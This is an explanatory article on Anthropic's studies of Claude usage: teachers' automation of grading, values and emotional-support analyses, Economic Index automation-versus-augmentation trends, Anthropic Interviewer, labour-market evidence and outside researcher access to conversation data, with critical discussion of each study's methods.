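| Group of tasks | Automation |
|---|---|
| Managing finances and fundraising | 65.0% |
| Keeping student records and evaluating performance | 48.9% |
| Managing admissions and enrolment | 44.7% |
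| Supervising students' academic work | 33.1% |
| Advising students | 32.5% |
| Writing grant proposals | 30.0% |
| Teaching, including course materials | 22.6% |

Teachers mostly handed over routine administration to Claude and stayed involved in teaching, where Claude needs context about the level of the class and what it has already covered. Grading calls for judgement about individual students, yet it belongs to the second most automated group of tasks. Anthropic called its 48.9% automation rate concerning.

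If 7% of the conversations were about assessment and 48.9% of those were automation, automated assessment made up only about 3.4% of the sample, or some 2,500 conversations. Part of that automation may be clerical, because the assessment category also includes keeping student records. Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for grading* says these conversations "turned the task fully over to the bot", but the automation label doesn't establish that, since the teacher may have rewritten the result.

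The Northeastern faculty rated AI least effective at grading. One professor who had tried using a language model to grade papers found the results "simply not good enough", and also felt morally obliged to do the work because students pay tuition for a teacher's time. Anthropic presents this as a disconnect between what teachers attempt and what they consider appropriate. But the conversations came from teachers around the world and the ratings from 22 people at one university, so the teachers who automate grading may be the ones who think it works.

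Handa told Axios that studying teachers through their chats with Claude has "fundamental limitations". The researchers may learn from Clio that a teacher asked for comments on a student's essay, but they cannot tell whether the student received those comments or whether the teacher edited them first or disclosed the use of AI. Handa said the research helps Anthropic track broad patterns and how they change.

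Tracking changes over time requires comparable periods, and these 11 days fell at the end of the academic year. Bent told NPR that 11 days in October could have given different results. In the same story, Marc Watkins, who studies AI in higher education at the University of Mississippi, said he feared a "nightmare scenario" in which students write papers with AI and teachers grade them with AI. The two reports make this scenario imaginable, but readers can't tell from them how often it happens, because neither links a student's essay to its grade.

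### Values and emotional support

Handa had a smaller part in two other studies from these months. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) asked which values Claude expresses in real conversations. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude then identified 3,307 distinct values that seemed to guide its answers. Helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%) were the most common. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations, resisted them in 5.4%, and found none to respond to in about 36%. The strongest resistance usually came when people wanted harmful or unethical content. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values accurate. The chief limitation is that Claude was judging its own conversations, and Huang and colleagues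 acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness in them. Handa is fourth of ten authors and contributed to the hierarchy into which they sorted the values.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), on which Handa is seventh of fifteen authors, examined how often people turn to Claude for emotional or psychological needs. From about 4.5 million conversations held from 6 to 18 April 2025, the researchers used Claude to exclude requests for content such as stories and blog posts, and to identify conversations involving interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. There were 131,484 of these, or 2.9% of the sample, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports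 a check on 100 conversations, in which Claude's classification by type matched the human raters' 84.3% of the time. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually to protect the user from harm. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end, though this could be because people often begin by describing a problem. The main limitation is that the researchers analysed single conversations rather than following people over time, so they could not tell whether anyone felt better afterwards or came to depend on Claude.

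## Later Economic Index reports and interviews with workers, 2025–2026

Handa appears only in the acknowledgements of the Economic Index reports of September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026. Peter McCrory is a lead author of all three. Two shorter reports from March and April 2025 name no authors. In this period, Handa led Anthropic Interviewer, a project that asks people about their use of AI instead of inferring it from their chats.

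### The split in Claude's chat app

The February 2025 paper found 57% augmentation and 43% automation. In *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Anthropic (2025) repeated the analysis on a million conversations from the 11 days after that model's release and found the same balance. Learning conversations, a type of augmentation, rose from about 23% to 28% of the total. Anthropic had stopped screening out conversations unrelated to work, which may have let in more casual questions, though it says both approaches gave similar results.

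Anthropic also published the split between automation and augmentation for individual tasks and occupations. Tasks from community and social service jobs were close to 75% augmentation, while computing tasks were nearer to an even split. Automation did not dominate in any broad occupational category.

By August, automation had become more common than augmentation. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, had risen from 27% to 39% since the first report. They suggested that this was because better models needed fewer corrections, or because users had learned to trust Claude with more. In November, augmentation was again more common.

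| Data from Claude's chat app | Augmentation | Automation | Model that labelled the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | 57% | 43% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The last two rows don't add up to 100% because their percentages are of all conversations, including those that fit none of the five patterns. Calculated the same way, the first report's figures are 56% and 41%.

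The labelling model changed each time. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the model used in March, they found 45% automation instead of 49%. If about 4% of conversations again fitted no pattern, augmentation would have been about 51%, and automation would not have overtaken it. The rise in directive use is more certain, because it appeared with both models and across many occupations.

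The same doubt applies to the swing back in November. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, had encouraged people to work more collaboratively. It also argued that the underlying trend was still towards automation, since automation's share, at 45%, was above the first report's 41%. But the fall since August and the rise since the first report were each four points, no larger than the gap between two models labelling the same data.

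The next report, *Learning curves*, covers one week in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had increased slightly, to 53% according to the trade publication PPC Land. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of winter holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Because the mix of users changed, augmentation could have increased slightly without anyone changing how they work.

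In the February data, users who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more with Claude and gave fewer directive requests than newer users, which is also evidence against the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, but people who found it useless had probably stopped using it by then.

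### Business software and agents

Companies' use of Claude through the API looks much more automated. Appel and colleagues put automation at 77% in August 2025, and it was still about three quarters in November. One would expect this from software that sends Claude thousands of invoices or emails to process. However, the API data consist of single requests and replies that are not linked to earlier exchanges, so someone who revises a document with Claude over five rounds can look like someone who gave five separate instructions.

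API automation then fell sharply in February 2026. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a large share of the API sample, and it breaks a programming job into many small requests. The fall may therefore reflect a change in the sample, so it is weak evidence that businesses were automating less.

Agents such as Claude Code can carry out a chain of steps on their own, which makes it harder to classify their use as automation or augmentation. In *AI's impact on software development*, Anthropic (2025) compared coding conversations from one week in April 2025 and classed 79% of those in Claude Code as automation, against 49% in the chat app. Nearly half of the Claude Code figure was feedback loops, in which a person typically returns with an error message. If these are not counted as automation, the shares fall to 44% and 28%, so Claude Code still involves more delegation, but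 automation no longer makes up most of its use. Anthropic acknowledged that feedback loops still need human supervision and that the framework would probably have to change.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, so such a session is not clearly either automation or augmentation.

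### New measures and a linked survey

The January 2026 report added five measures, which Anthropic calls "economic primitives". Claude estimates each one by answering set questions about a conversation:

- **Task complexity:** how long the task would take a person with and without AI, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
- **Skill:** how many years of education a reader would need to understand the request and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone.
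- **Purpose:** work, coursework or personal use.
- **Autonomy:** how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5.
- **Success:** whether Claude completed the task.

Autonomy measures how much Claude decides for itself, which the older split between automation and augmentation did not capture. "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but it leaves Claude little to decide. Complexity distinguishes tasks that share a label in O*NET, where "debugging" can mean fixing one small error or reworking an entire program.

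Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chat conversations but only 49% of API records, where it could not see later corrections. Anthropic had estimated from the time Claude saves that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. Multiplying each task's savings by its success rate lowered this estimate to 1.2 points using the chat data and 1.0 using the API data. All of these figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own work. Anthropic checked the new measures against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations and claims only that they are directionally accurate.

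The June 2026 report applied the autonomy scale to agents. Anthropic grouped ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, its agent for general tasks, and compared them with Claude Code, which scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they asked for the same kind of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. The choice of model did not explain the whole gap, which was still 0.26 points when both products ran on Sonnet.

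The same report linked usage to a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026. The researchers sampled up to 20 recent sessions from each of about 9,700 respondents and measured what share was automation. People with a higher share of automation expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year, but they were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding new work. They were no less likely than others to say they learned more by using AI, although people can lose skills without noticing.

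Enthusiasts may be more willing to delegate. The result held when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Computing workers were also overrepresented, at roughly 30% of respondents against 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. The survey therefore shows how regular Claude users see their prospects, which may differ from what happens to them.

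### Interviews by Claude

Handa had said that chats alone could not show whether a teacher edited or even used Claude's answers. Anthropic Interviewer was an attempt to learn about this part of people's work by asking them. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) says that Handa led the project, designed and prototyped the tool, ran the surveys, interviews and analysis, and wrote the report. Michael Stern led the work to build the tool into Claude's chat app.

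The researchers give the tool their goals and hypotheses. It drafts questions and a plan for the conversation, which they edit. It then interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting its questions to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher works with the tool to analyse the transcripts and select quotations, and a separate AI tool groups common themes and counts how many people raised them.

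The first test covered 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a general range of occupations, 125 from creative work and 125 from science. In the general group, 86% said AI saved them time, but 69% mentioned social stigma around using it at work. A fact-checker who had heard a colleague say they hated AI "just said nothing". Some 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, and 48% had considered moving towards jobs overseeing AI systems.

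Of the 125 creative workers, 97% said AI saved them time. One photographer had cut turnaround from 12 weeks to about three. All of them wanted to keep control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had led. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Scientists mostly used AI for writing, coding and reading the literature. Trust was the main obstacle to using it more in 79% of their interviews. A mathematician said that checking the output took as long as doing the work would have.

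Participants came from crowdworking platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay, but all had another main occupation. They were mostly Western and may have been more comfortable with AI than other workers. They also knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which could have softened their criticism. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or higher out of 7. This suggests they did not mind the format, but it is little evidence of whether they were more candid than they would have been with a human.

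Of the participants, 65% described their use of AI as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. The latest Index data at the time showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic suggested that the results might differ because the samples were different, because participants also used other companies' AI, because they revised Claude's answers after the chat, or because they saw their own use as more collaborative than it was.

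A simpler possible explanation is that the interviews count people and the Index counts conversations. Suppose that 65 people have four augmentation chats each, and 35 people have eight automation chats each. Augmentation would then account for 260 of the 540 chats, or 48%, even though 65% of the people correctly described their use as augmentation. The gap therefore doesn't show whether people judge their own habits accurately. Only a comparison of answers and chats from the same people could show that. Anthropic now says it may combine interview answers with aggregated summaries of participants' Claude use.

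Handa also co-authored a much larger study, led by Saffron Huang, which used the tool to interview 81,000 Claude users in December 2025. The users reported large productivity gains but also worried about losing work. This worry was most common among people early in their careers and those in occupations where Claude already does the most work.

### Does automation predict job losses?

The best-known evidence that the split matters for employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen combined the Index's data with US payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used Claude mainly for automation. In its January report,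 Anthropic presents the study as an encouraging sign that its measures capture something real about the labour market.

The study does not show that the split can forecast job losses. Much of the decline came before the usage data, and something else about the automated occupations could have reduced hiring. Programming, for example, had a hiring boom during the pandemic, although the economists controlled for shocks to individual firms.

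The Budget Lab at Yale, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no sign that automation, augmentation or exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. Both findings can be true, because the Yale researchers looked at the workforce as a whole, where a fall in employment among young workers in a few occupations would be hard to see.

Anthropic's later research also suggests that AI affects employment more through hiring than through layoffs. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Working with AI* (not the Microsoft study of the same name), interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. These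 companies are unusually committed to AI, and neither result shows what would have happened without it. But if AI mainly reduces hiring, counting layoffs would miss most of its effect on employment.

Other AI companies' usage studies do not settle the question. Chatterji and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT, classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice and 40% as asking it to do something, such as draft a text. Among work messages, requests to do something made up 56%. These shares resemble the near-even split in Claude's chats, although a request for a draft doesn't show how much of it the user will rewrite. Tomlinson and colleagues, who studied Bing Copilot, warn against predicting job losses from usage. Cash machines took over a central part of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers grew because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

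The effect on a job may depend more on which tasks AI takes over than on how many, so a single automation percentage can miss important differences between jobs. The January 2026 report gives travel agents and property managers as examples. Claude already helps to plan itineraries, which leaves travel agents with simpler work such as issuing tickets and taking payments. More people could do that work, so one economic theory predicts lower wages but more employment. For property managers, Claude handles routine record-keeping and leaves the negotiating, which fewer people can do, so the same theory predicts higher wages but fewer jobs. These predictions are speculative.

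### Outside access to the data

Anthropic decides which conversations to sample, how to label them and what to publish, and it sells the product it is studying. Its public datasets partly address these concerns by letting outsiders such as the Stanford economists test the split against independent employment records. The March 2025 release also included 630 categories of use that did not rely on O*NET. But outsiders receive only totals based on Claude's labels, so they cannot relabel the underlying chats, the check that changed the August 2025 result.

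In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each, using their own research questions: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not otherwise block findings it disliked.

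The Stanford group found that people set the goal in nearly three quarters of conversations, with Claude in a supporting role, and tended to rework what it produced instead of copying it. In more than half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. People can evidently delegate such work and still direct it, which the two-way split between automation and augmentation doesn't capture.

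METR tested one of the assumptions behind the productivity estimates by comparing Claude's predictions of how long programming tasks take with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, meaning Claude generally predicted longer times for tasks that took longer, but its predictions could still be consistently too high or too low.

The outside researchers never saw the conversations either. Claude answered their questions about each one, and the researchers received the categories and percentages. Anthropic's staff normally refine such questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for the outside groups. The groups instead practised on WildChat, where they could read the chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic also removed or altered some categories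 that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. These changes affected less than 5% of each study.

The programme therefore lets outsiders control the questions and conclusions, but not the sample or the model that does the labelling. Anthropic also chose the three groups. It has invited other researchers to express interest, but says the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and has not decided how far to expand the programme.
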